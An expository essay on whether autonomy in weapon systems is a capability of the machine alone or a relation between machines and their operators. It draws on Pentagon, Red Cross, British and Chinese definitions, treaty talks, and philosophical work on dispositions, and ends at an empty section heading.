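# Whether weapon autonomy is a property of human-machine systems or of machines alone

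## What a weapon system decides and where people stand in it

An autonomous weapon, as the term is most often used, picks out and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Armed forces have long had weapons that come close to this. In the Second World War, German submarines fired a torpedo, the Zaunkönig, that steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone pulling a trigger. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects.

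People still disagree about whether "autonomous" describes something a machine can do or an arrangement between the machine and the people around it. On the second view, the same gun may become more autonomous when a different crew takes the watch. Following one attack from beginning to end helps show where the two views differ.

### One attack, step by step

A single object rarely carries out an attack alone. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) prefer to speak of a weapon system, meaning the munition together with the launcher, sensors, software, communication links and targeting process that an attack needs. One of their examples is a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see.

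The fighter's radar detects the aircraft as an echo, and a computer tracks the echo to work out its height, speed and course. The next step is to identify the aircraft. Boulanin (2016) explains in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* that identification software usually works by pattern recognition, comparing the incoming data with example patterns in a computer's memory. The fighter also has a radio system that helps to tell friend from foe. The pilot sees the results on a display, but never sees a picture of the other aircraft.

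Next the pilot selects an aircraft, or a group of aircraft, to attack. In a fighter the person who selects the target also approves it, so the two steps happen together. They are separate in systems where a computer proposes a target and a person accepts or refuses it. After the pilot fires, the missile guides itself in one of two ways. It may have locked on to the target before launch, or it may fly to a point in the sky, switch on its seeker (the sensor in its nose) and home in on whatever there fits its parameters. In the second case the missile carries no data about the particular aircraft the pilot has in mind, so the pilot has to time and aim the launch to keep anything else out of the seeker's field of view.

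The last step is stopping, which the pilot cannot do because nobody can recall this missile. Some other weapons allow it. Operators can give the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile a new target in flight through its communications link.

The machine carries out most of this attack, including all of the final stretch. Scharre and Horowitz still don't call the missile an autonomous weapon, because a person decided which aircraft to attack. Most definitions of autonomous weapons use the same two functions, selecting (settling on a specific target) and engaging (applying force to it).

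Selection is the most difficult case, because a seeker that homes in on anything of the right kind also seems to be selecting. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that both destroy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. It is useful only if someone fires it at a radar they already know about. The Israeli Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. Its operators send it to search an area without knowing which radar it will hit. A weapon of the Harpy's type need not have more sophisticated sensors or software than a homing missile. The difference is that the person launching a HARM has already chosen a particular radar, while the person launching a Harpy has chosen only a kind of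 target and a region.

The chair of the treaty talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made much the same distinction in September 2026. According to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, he told delegates that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the attacking personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects within which the system selects targets.

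The parts that carry out this sequence need not be on the same vehicle. One ship's radar can find a target, a computer ashore can identify it and a second ship can fire. Boulanin calls autonomy "self-contained" when a single machine holds all the technology and "distributed" when a network of machines shares it. The treaty negotiators' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), also allows for this. It uses the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components and does not mention a common hull or airframe.

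### One gun, three settings

The human role in a weapon system is usually described in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself and nobody can intervene.

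A ship's defensive gun, such as the American Phalanx or the Dutch Goalkeeper, shows the difference. A radar finds an incoming missile, and a computer aims the gun and opens fire. Suppose that such a gun has a switch with two positions. In the first, it fires only after an officer at a console has pressed a button to approve the target. In the second, it fires unless the officer stops it. If the officer leaves the gun in the second position and walks out, and no one takes over, that creates a third setting even though the switch has not moved.

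| Step | In the loop (officer approves) | On the loop (officer can veto) | Out of the loop (empty console) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, track, identify | Radar and computer | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
| Select | Computer proposes | Computer | Computer |
| Approve | Officer | Nobody | Nobody |
| Aim and fire | Computer, once the officer approves | Computer | Computer |
| Stop | Officer | Officer | Nobody |

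Scharre and Horowitz put Phalanx and Goalkeeper, as normally used, in the middle column. In 2015 they counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing similar defences for ships, land bases and vehicles. They concede that the supervisors may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot, but the supervisors can still prevent the next one. Because they are on the same ship or base as the weapon, they can also shut it down by hand if the software fails.

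It is hard to tell from common usage whether these guns are autonomous or merely automatic. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), Scharre writes that people tend to use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses (a toaster, a trip wire), "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules (a programmable thermostat), and "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict directly by inspecting their code. He adds that there are no clear boundaries between these categories. Boulanin reports that experts contest the boundaries both within and between their fields, and that in practice it has proved hard to determine where a given system falls.

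The ship's gun follows rules that people wrote in advance, so on this scale of sophistication it looks automated at best. By the loop terms, it is autonomous under supervision. The two classifications are compatible because the scale measures how complicated the machine is, while the loop terms describe who can intervene. A very simple device, such as the standard example of a landmine, can be entirely outside human control.

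Scharre also concludes that calling a machine autonomous means nothing unless one names the task. A mine and a toaster both work without supervision, but only the mine is a matter for arms control. A missile may choose its own route around a hill and still strike only the target that a person picked. From here on, "autonomy" means autonomy in selecting and engaging targets unless another task is specified.

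### The question

For a fixed task, the question is whether a weapon's autonomy changes when its hardware and software stay the same and only the operator, the time available or the network changes. If it does, autonomy is relational, meaning it depends on the machine's relationship to people and other machines. Otherwise, autonomy belongs to the machine.

The ship's gun gives a clean case for the operator. When the officer leaves the console, nothing happens to the radar, the computer or the barrel. Someone who thinks of autonomy as a capability will say that the gun is exactly as autonomous as it was a minute earlier, and that the ship has become more dangerous for another reason. Someone who thinks of it as a relation will say that the gun has just become more autonomous, since a check on its fire has gone. (Turning the switch from approval to veto is a poorer test. It alters what the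 software will do without a button press, so either side can claim the result.)

Time matters in a similar way. If the officer stays in the chair but the incoming missile is very fast instead of slow, the decision window might shrink from most of a minute to a few seconds. This window is the time a person has to judge and act between detection and the last moment at which the gun can usefully fire or be stopped. The machine and the officer haven't changed, but it is less clear whether the officer still supervises anything.

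Networked weapons are a harder case. Suppose the gun switches from its own ship's radar to another vessel's. The weapon system has changed even though the gun hasn't, because a weapon system includes its sensors and links by definition. Someone who holds that autonomy belongs to the machine alone can therefore reply that this is a different machine with different capabilities. Anyone applying the test to a networked weapon must first decide what counts as part of the weapon.

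There are four main views:

- On the machine view, autonomy is a capability of the weapon, whoever supervises it.
- On the joint view, autonomy belongs to a machine and its operators together, for a given task and setting. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2012 that "all autonomous systems are joint human-machine cognitive systems".
- On the distributed view, the power to decide is spread over people, software and institutions, with no fixed boundary around the system.
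- On the human-control view, rules should state what people must control and need not settle where autonomy lies. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used the language of this view in November 2026, when in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) it urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

### What hangs on the answer

Two people could agree on every fact about the gun and its crew and still give different answers, so the dispute is partly about words. But people who write treaties, test weapons or investigate attacks have to act on some answer, and their choice will affect what they do.

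On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of experts agreed on a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that 128 states supported the agreement. Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch noted that the wording rests on capability. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the United Nations transcript, and the group had rejected proposals to base the definition on a system's design purpose or primary function.

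Read literally, this wording would seem to cover the ship's gun even while its crew keeps it on the approval setting, since the gun could fire unprompted if someone turned the switch. Under a relational wording, whether the treaty covered the gun would change as officers came and went, which would make inspection very difficult. But a relational wording would distinguish an attentive crew from an empty room, as a treaty on this subject presumably should.

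The list of steps also matters, because each step a weapon must perform to be covered can exclude some weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how delegates argued at length in September 2025 over the term "identify" and over which functions the wording should include besides selecting and engaging. None of this is binding yet. In November 2026 governments gave themselves two years to suggest rules, which NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported could be legally binding or optional.

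If autonomy belongs to the machine, testers can test the sensor, the software and the munition, and certify the result for any crew, but if it belongs to machine and crew together, a test without the crew is incomplete. A fighter pilot's missile that locks on after launch hits the right aircraft largely because the pilot followed the right procedure, and examining the missile alone would not reveal whether pilots do so under pressure. Scharre and Horowitz argue that, for guided weapons in general, one has to examine the doctrine and procedures for their use as well as the technical specifications. The elements that the experts agreed in 2026 also tend to support this view. Presenting them to the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch said that the measures against risk rest on a requirement that people can understand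 a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances".

Any of several people might have to answer for a wrongful attack, but the machine does not. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a binding treaty, welcomed a passage in the negotiators' draft stating that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Suppose the ship's gun shoots down an airliner. If the gun was autonomous regardless of what the officer did, attention turns to the commander who switched it on and to the engineers and officials who judged it fit for use. If its autonomy depended on the officer's supervision, an investigator will want to know who was at the console, how many seconds they had and what the screen showed them. If the radar track came from another ship, the investigator may need to start there.

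## The view that autonomy is a capability of the machine

On the machine view, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, whether or not anybody is watching it. The best-known definition of this kind is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which has regulated autonomy in the department's weapons since 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies the term "autonomous weapon system" to any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

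### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

Because of the word "can", a weapon meets the definition if it is able to work without an operator, even if one is standing by to intervene. The definition explicitly includes weapons that operators can override. The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), called these weapons "human-supervised". Since 2023 the term has been "operator-supervised", but the rule is the same. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, observed that the new directive preserves the old definition.

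The ship's gun is therefore an autonomous weapon when its officer can veto an engagement, and it remains one if the officer falls asleep. It seems to be one even when it is set to require the officer's approval, because the 2023 text counts systems "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" as autonomous weapons. The gun also stays in the supervised category when nobody is at the console, because the Pentagon's definition requires only that the system be designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

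Supervision does affect who has to approve a weapon. Most autonomous weapons need the consent of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon exempts supervised weapons from this review if they defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects, not people, but it still classifies them as autonomous.

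The Directive defines semi-autonomous weapons differently, by intended use rather than capability. Such a weapon "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that can choose its own targets, but that its owners mean to use only against targets they have chosen, would therefore appear to meet the definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous because of the procedures their crews follow in aiming them. If a crew ignored those procedures, the reason for calling the missile semi-autonomous would be gone, even though the missile itself had not changed.

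Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article from the summer of 2026, describes a weapon that falls between the two definitions. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each attack. The article concludes that a weapon's autonomy lies partly in "the choice to let it do so". This departs from the machine view, under which the drone's autonomy depends on what stops it from attacking by itself. If its software waits for the operator's consent, the drone as configured cannot attack unaided. If it could attack without that consent and operators merely have orders to approve every strike, it still has the capability.

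A new version of the Directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. No new text had been found by early December. The memorandum leaves the definition to the Pentagon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The test could then still be what the system "can" do, but the system would be much larger than a gun or a drone.

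### The Red Cross, Britain and China

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted a definition much like the American one. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. According to the ICRC, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as a certain kind of radar signal. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

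A weapon's sensors and target profiles are part of the machine, but its user's knowledge is not. Suppose the crew of a Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches an area for radars, learn from a spy that the area contains exactly one radar. They now know the target, but the Harpy has not changed, and it would be odd to call it less autonomous. The ICRC presents the user's ignorance of the target as a consequence of how such weapons work, so it is probably best to define autonomy by the mechanism and treat the ignorance as its usual result.

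Britain set a much higher standard. Its 2011 doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a phrase Boulanin also quotes. Such a system would choose for itself among several courses of action to bring about what its commander wants. Anything less was only automated. By this standard, neither the Harpy nor the ship's gun on any setting is autonomous.

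The British definition nonetheless sets a standard for machines. An autonomous system must not depend on human oversight, but the doctrine added that oversight "may still be present", so under this definition too, a supervised system can count as autonomous. However, the doctrine also allowed that the individual actions of an autonomous aircraft might be unpredictable, and predictability depends on who is predicting. For example, the engineer who wrote the code may foresee a turn that surprises the operator.

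The high threshold was convenient in 2011, when no weapon met it, but it is harder to apply now. Just Security reports that Scale AI has described a form of "agentic warfare" in which software plans, tests and carries out actions in several steps and proposes courses of action to commanders. One can doubt that such software understands anything, but classifying a weapon would then depend on an unresolved question in the philosophy of mind. British policy has since put more weight on the people involved. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives Britain's standard of November 2024 as "appropriate human oversight".

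China's April 2018 position paper for the treaty talks in Geneva listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons. They are lethal. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task. Nobody can terminate them once they have started. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, setting and target. They learn from their surroundings and extend their functions beyond what people expect.

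Several of these conditions mix the machine's properties with its circumstances. A weapon may be impossible to stop because its hardware lacks a radio receiver or because an enemy is jamming the link. A weapon can be unstoppable without selecting its own targets, as when a fighter pilot fires a homing missile that nobody can recall at a target a person chose. Learning is a property of the software, but whether the results exceed expectations depends on whose expectations they are. An army could also keep a weapon outside the definition by fitting an off switch. A ban on weapons with all five features would prohibit few weapons that a commander would want to use.

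| Condition | Where it appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Can select and engage without further intervention | United States | The machine |
| Strikes when sensor data fit a stored profile | Red Cross | The machine |
| User does not know the specific target, time or place | Red Cross | The user's knowledge |
| Grasps a commander's intent | Britain | The machine |
| Individual actions may be unpredictable | Britain | The machine and whoever is predicting |
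| No human intervention during the whole task | China | How people use it |
| No means of termination | China | The machine, or its link to people |
| Learns beyond human expectations | China | The machine and what people expect |

### Independence, cognitive skills and architecture

These definitions differ in what they mean by "autonomy", as well as in how much of it they require. In *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use* (2016), the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor and the computer scientist Andrea Omicini distinguish three ideas that writers have called "autonomy".

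One sense of autonomy is independence. A system is independent to the extent that it can accomplish a task by itself, without needing another person or machine to monitor or direct it once it has started. Sartor and Omicini find this idea in a definition by the Defense Science Board, which called autonomy "a capability (or a set of capabilities)" even though it also described all autonomous systems as joint human-machine systems. They also find it in the work of the roboticist George Bekey, who described autonomy as a capacity to operate in the real world without external control.

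Another view defines autonomy as cognitive skill, above all the ability to learn. In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call an agent autonomous if it can learn enough to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge. Such an agent can adapt to new situations without being reprogrammed.

The remaining idea concerns architecture, meaning how the system is organised inside. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study artificial agents, argue that an autonomous system interprets its environment, selects which stimuli to consider and has internal states that help determine what it does. They do not count a system that merely reacts to stimuli as autonomous.

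A machine can have one of these properties without the others. A landmine is independent, but it learns nothing and has almost no internal organisation. The ship's gun is independent and has a modest architecture, since it tracks several objects at once and uses those tracks to direct its fire. In the simple form described here, though, it learns nothing from one attack to the next. A program that teaches itself to recognise new vehicles but only advises an analyst has considerable cognitive skill and no independence in the use of force.

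The American and Red Cross definitions are about independence. Britain's also requires a sophisticated architecture, and China's adds learning. Independence seems the right criterion for rules about the use of force, because a simple weapon that fires unprompted can kill a bystander without anyone's approval, while a highly intelligent one that always waits for consent cannot. Under Sartor and Omicini's description, a supervised machine could still be independent, as long as it doesn't need the supervision.

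### The case for the machine view

People have to classify weapons long before they know who will operate them. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, when the weapon may have no crew or ship. They can examine the design and later test the hardware and code, but they cannot check who will be on watch ten years later. Treaty inspectors would be in a worse position, because if the classification depended on staffing, a navy could put an attentive officer at every console just for the day of the inspection.

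Code is harder to inspect than a gun barrel. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 briefing for American legislators, warned that lawyers who review autonomous weapons may need technical insight, or even simulations, that they don't need for ordinary weapons. A software update can also give a weapon a new capability after inspection, so the Department of Defense requires further tests when the software changes. Inspection therefore has to continue as the software changes, but the new code exists and can be tested.

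Another argument for this view is that two drones under equally close supervision can behave differently once an enemy jams their radio links. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, describes the American Predator and Reaper drones, which are programmed to fly in circles or return to base if they lose contact with the operator. Russia's V2U, which Just Security says entered service in February 2025, can reportedly go on to find and attack targets without an operator.

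The jamming gave neither drone a new ability. If they behave differently afterwards, they must already have differed while both operators were in full control. Proponents of the machine view call that difference autonomy. Anyone who says that the two drones were equally lacking in autonomy before the jamming needs another way to describe the difference. The Pentagon's drafters had this problem in mind in 2012. Their original text required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable to select new targets by themselves when communications failed. The 2023 version omits this rule.

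On this view, a weapon can have autonomy that it never gets to exercise, though this may sound strange. Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility is the usual example. On a simple account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Mark Johnston pointed out in 1992 that this can't be quite right, because a glass with packing inside it may survive the blow and still be fragile. Philosophers now say that the packing "masks" the fragility.

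An officer with a veto can stop a gun from firing without making it less autonomous, roughly as packing protects a glass without making it less fragile. The officer is there because the gun would otherwise fire at whatever fits its rules. The Pentagon's phrase "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" is therefore no more contradictory than "carefully packed fragile glass".

The approval setting fits the comparison less well. Changing it alters what the software will do, so it is more like toughening the glass than packing it. A defender of the machine view can answer that the gun still has the capability indirectly, since anyone at the console could restore it in a second. But many things have capabilities in this indirect sense. A person who has never studied French is able to learn it, and we don't call that person a French speaker. Many guided missiles might need only a software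 update to hunt on their own. Defenders of the machine view therefore have to specify how readily available a capability must be to count. The Pentagon's practice of counting the modes a weapon already has sets a sensible threshold, because changing modes takes no new engineering.

### Mines and thermostats

If a machine is autonomous whenever it operates without human help, many simple devices are autonomous. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room on its own. An armed landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it, and its "target profile" is a weight above a set threshold. A definition that puts landmines in the same class as AI-guided drones may miss what worries people about the drones.

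The Pentagon avoids the problem by excluding mines from the Directive, but the exclusion doesn't explain why a mine should fall outside the definition. The Congressional Research Service comes closer to giving a reason. It found that writers on the subject tend to judge autonomy by target specificity, meaning how precisely people have specified what, where and when the weapon should strike, and execution flexibility, meaning how wide a range of actions the weapon can start by itself. A mine can take only one action, so most people don't think of it as autonomous.

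This reply excludes too much. The same briefing lists a defensive gun emplacement alongside the mine and the tripwire as an example of a tightly constrained system. If the mine doesn't count as autonomous because it lacks flexibility, the ship's gun probably doesn't either, yet the gun is one of the clearest cases of a machine that selects and engages targets by itself. Requiring learning or an elaborate architecture would also exclude the gun.

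It seems better to accept that the machine view counts mines as autonomous weapons. Thermostats are excluded once the task is the use of force, but mines are not, and the ICRC has itself described mines as a rudimentary kind of autonomous weapon. Governments may have good reasons to deal with mines under separate rules, as they already do. The drawback is that "autonomous", in the machine view's sense, no longer indicates how advanced or dangerous a weapon is.

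### The same weapon in different surroundings

What a machine can do depends on where it is. A seeker that reliably finds tanks in a desert may be useless in a town full of lorries, and a drone that steers by camera can't do much in fog. The Pentagon's procedures reflect this. They require a new senior review if the intended environment, the set of targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, which can apply even when the algorithm is the same.

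Much of this objection concerns how well the weapon performs, not whether it acts alone. Difficult surroundings can make a weapon unreliable without making it less autonomous. A seeker that mistakes a lorry for a tank, for example, has still selected the lorry without anyone's help.

When surroundings affect whether a weapon can act, a description of its capability needs to include those conditions. Engineers rate an aircraft engine's power at sea level and at altitude. The engine delivers less power in thin air, but these ratings describe the engine and don't change as the aircraft climbs. Similarly, "can select and engage ships in open water by day" may be true of a weapon even while it sits in a warehouse.

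The Congressional Research Service argues that a weapon "occupies a range rather than a point" on the scale of autonomy, because people set its target and freedom of action afresh for each mission, and that it has a specific degree of autonomy only once someone has set it in motion. People who discuss the autonomy of a weapon as a whole usually mean the most autonomous way of using it, and the Service thinks this may mislead legislators into judging platforms when they should be judging conditions of use. Someone who holds the machine view can agree with nearly all of this, since the range belongs to the machine and knowing its upper end is useful to anyone who has to plan for the worst. But the machine view can't be used to determine how autonomously the weapon is operating at a given moment, and commanders often need to know that more than they need to know the upper end of its range.

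Just Security describes a case where the surroundings change a weapon's classification. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. Under the Directive, a "particular formation" is a specific target group, so the weapons are semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the brigade or the drones are choosing the targets. The drones' software is the same in either case, and they were able to hunt for single tanks all along. Judging them by their capabilities alone, as the machine view does, doesn't settle whether they are attacking a target that a person selected, because that depends partly on what the tanks did.

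### A key and its lock

The glass example supports the machine view only if autonomy is the same kind of disposition as fragility. A glass stays fragile wherever it is. Philosophers used to assume that all dispositions were like this, so that two internally identical objects would have the same dispositions. Jennifer McKitrick argued against this assumption in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003). A key has the power to open a certain door, but loses it if a locksmith changes the lock, even though the key's shape and metal stay the same. Two identical keys can also differ in this power if only one still has a matching door. McKitrick also gave weight and vulnerability as examples.

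This matters because the definitions rely heavily on the word "can". McKitrick's key shows that even if autonomy is a capability, it may not be located inside the weapon. For example, a missile launcher might fire at any target whose coordinates reach it in the right format. At first a sailor reads the coordinates from a radar screen and types them in. Later the navy connects the radar directly to the launcher. The launcher can now fire with no operator involved, although the launcher itself has not changed.

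In 1980, Sydney Shoemaker suggested a way of handling such cases, also using a key. A key can lose the power to open locks of a certain design only if the key itself changes, but it can lose the power to open a particular front door if someone changes the lock. Similarly, the launcher has an internal capability (firing on coordinates in a given format) and an external one (attacking ships in this strait without a sailor's help). The machine view can easily account for the internal capability, but people are afraid of the external one.

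The other reply is to count the radar as part of the weapon system. A launcher and its radar together have a capability that neither has alone, as a key and its lock do. This restores the link between capability and machine, but proponents of the machine view must then explain why the system includes the radar and not the sailor. Including the sailor as well would give the joint view. Proponents can answer that they define autonomy by what the equipment can do without an operator, which makes sense only if the operator is not part of the equipment. This justifies excluding people from the system, but it doesn't settle how many radars, computers and ships to include.

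McKitrick's example of vulnerability may be the more troublesome one. A town becomes more vulnerable when its garrison leaves, even though its walls haven't changed. Scherer similarly understands autonomy as the degree to which a weapon operates free from human direction, monitoring and control. On his account, a weapon under constant real-time control may have no more "practical autonomy" than a remotely piloted drone, and it would gain some when its controllers left. In ordinary English, autonomy can mean either the ability to act without a supervisor, which is a property of the machine like fragility, or the absence of a supervisor, which is a circumstance like being undefended. The Pentagon chose the first meaning when it wrote "can". That meaning suits an official deciding whether to buy the ship's gun, but the captain can't learn from it whether anyone is at the console.

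## The view that autonomy belongs to human and machine together

On the joint view, a gun and the officer operating it form one system. They share the work of finding, choosing and firing at targets, and "autonomy" describes how much of that work the machine does without the officer. If the officer leaves, the division of work changes, and so does the system's autonomy.

The best-known military statement of this view is the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Pentagon had asked the Board to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively" and to explain what was preventing this. The Board concluded that one obstacle was the habit of treating autonomy as "an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation". It wanted designers and commanders to think about how the vehicle and its operators work together.

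Drones had given the Board good reason to think this, because most of the system lay outside the aircraft. The Board found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The Predator drone collected so much data that the armed forces needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, and only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers at the Pentagon usually described autonomy in levels. The Board traced the habit to popular versions of work that the engineer Thomas Sheridan did for NASA in the 1970s. The best-known version of Sheridan's scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them down and recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level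 7 up it acts first, then always informs the person (7), informs them if they ask (8), informs them if it judges that it should (9), or ignores them (10).

The ship's gun is at level 5 when its officer has to approve each target and at level 6 when the officer has a veto. It is harder to classify when nobody is at the console. The software still allows time for a veto, as at level 6, but nobody is there to use it, so in practice the gun is closer to level 7 or above. According to the Board, Sheridan meant the scale to describe how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment, which favours the higher level. People who use the scale to classify machines would put the gun at level 6.

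The Board objected mainly to this second use. The armed services had turned the levels into roadmaps, in which each level was a harder milestone for engineers. This drew attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator. The approach was also based on the assumption that a vehicle has one level at a time. A drone might hold its course unaided, point its camera where an operator tells it to and wait for a person's order before releasing a weapon, all at the same time. The division of work also shifts during a mission, so designers can't fix one level for the whole flight. The Board advised the Pentagon to abandon levels altogether.

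A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), supported the Board and added seven complaints. One was that the levels can't always be ranked. Suppose one weapon picks its own target but waits for approval, while a person picks the other weapon's target but can't call it back. It is hard to say which is more autonomous. They also complained that the levels give designers little guidance, for instance on how to make a machine understandable to the people who work with it.

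These objections are convincing against giving a whole vehicle one level, but weaker against giving a level to one function at one time. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, which answers much of the complaint. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" also form a short scale of levels for a single function. A treaty needs a threshold somewhere, so the Board's advice suits drone designers better than treaty drafters.

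### Echelons, phases and trade-offs

Instead of using levels, the Board proposed looking at every design in three ways, one of which is by echelon, or level of command. An operator steers the vehicle and points its sensors, a team leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation. People at each echelon can hand different functions to a computer. For example, the officer at the gun might approve every shot while a commander ashore relies on software to decide which ship defends which part of the sky.

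The division of work between people and machines can also change with the phase of the mission. Before launch, software may plan the route, and people may set limits on what the machine can do later. During the mission, new targets or bad weather can make the plan obsolete, and people and computers may have to swap roles. At the end, a drone that needed close attention over the target may fly home and land by itself with almost no supervision.

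The Board also listed five trade-offs that designers make, often without noticing:

- the best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones
- following a plan efficiently against checking whether it still fits
- central control against control spread over several units
- local detail against the wider picture
- short-term against long-term goals

The trade-off between performance and resilience seems the most important for weapons. An algorithm tuned to the expected targets may fail on an unusual one, and then somebody has to step in. In the Board's experience, adding automation without allowing for this often increased the number of people needed.

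This framework gives designers questions to ask, but it doesn't determine whether a given weapon is autonomous. The Board may not have seen a need to settle that question. It assumed that a human would stay in the loop for decisions such as releasing weapons, so it was not writing with the Harpy in mind.

### What the Board changed in 2016

Four years later, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) gave a stricter definition, in which autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity" that may act within set limits. Delegation is relational because it requires somebody to delegate, and that person can usually take the authority back. But the Board now also required the machine itself to be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. A system that follows fixed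 rules without deviation is only automated.

In 2012 the Board had counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. It noted that engineers first used the word for the spinning-ball governor that regulates a steam engine. The 2016 definition excludes the governor. It also seems to exclude the ship's gun on every setting, even if a crew left it to fire by itself all night, because the gun follows rules that people wrote in advance. Britain's 2011 doctrine had the same drawback.

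Still, the 2016 definition usefully separates permission from ability. A drone that can plan its own attacks but is locked in a hangar has only the ability, while a tripwire has only the permission. Bradshaw and colleagues, whom the Board cited, had already drawn a similar distinction more carefully.

### Two dimensions or three

Bradshaw and colleagues point out that "autonomy" has two everyday meanings. It can mean self-sufficiency, as when someone can live independently, or self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control, as in an "autonomous region". A machine can have either without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers managed them closely because a mistake would have had such serious consequences.

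The authors call it under-reliance to give a machine less freedom than its abilities justify, and over-trust to give it more. A machine with little freedom and little ability is a burden on its operators. When a machine has a great deal of both, the people around it may not understand what it is doing.

Each side of the disagreement over the ship's gun is right about one of these meanings. When the officer leaves, the gun becomes more self-directed, but its self-sufficiency stays the same.

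Bradshaw and colleagues would not accept that this fully settles the disagreement, since they think self-sufficiency also depends on the situation. A household thermostat works well without supervision indoors, but it isn't designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. A defender of the machine view can reply, as with the aircraft engine, that "works unaided indoors" is a good description of the thermostat. That reply seems right for self-sufficiency but doesn't work for self-directedness, because even a complete description of a machine leaves out whether anybody is directing it.

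Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three dimensions of autonomy. The word can refer to the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, or the type of task that people have automated. Only complexity is a property of the machine alone. A question such as "How autonomous is this drone?" may therefore have three unrelated answers.

The two authors say that the dimensions are independent. This is true by definition, as the landmine shows, but in practice one dimension can affect another. A more complex machine is harder to predict, so an officer with the same power of veto may supervise it less well.

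Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous weapon mostly by its relationship to the people who use it. Their definition covers any weapon intended to select and attack targets that no person has specifically chosen. It depends on what a person has decided and how people intend to use the weapon, whereas the Pentagon's directive depends on what the weapon can do. They also suggest "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" as clearer names. They use the word "decision" only for people, to avoid arguments about machine intelligence and free will.

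### From the operator to the programmer

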